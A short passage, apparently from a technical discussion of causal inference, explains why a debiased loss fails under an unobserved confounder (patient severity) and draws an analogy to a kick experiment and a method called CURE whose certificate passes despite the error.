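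The debiased loss would not help. Without severity, every treated patient has an apparent propensity of 0.5 and so a weight of 2. The preliminary model predicts that 225 of the 500 will recover, which matches the actual number, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.45. The same error could occur in kick2c if whoever chose the kicks felt a gust that the opening frames didn't show. New clips would expose it if a rule picked the kicks without regard to the gust and someone analysed those clips separately from the old log. But CURE collects new clips only when the certificate fails, and here it passes.
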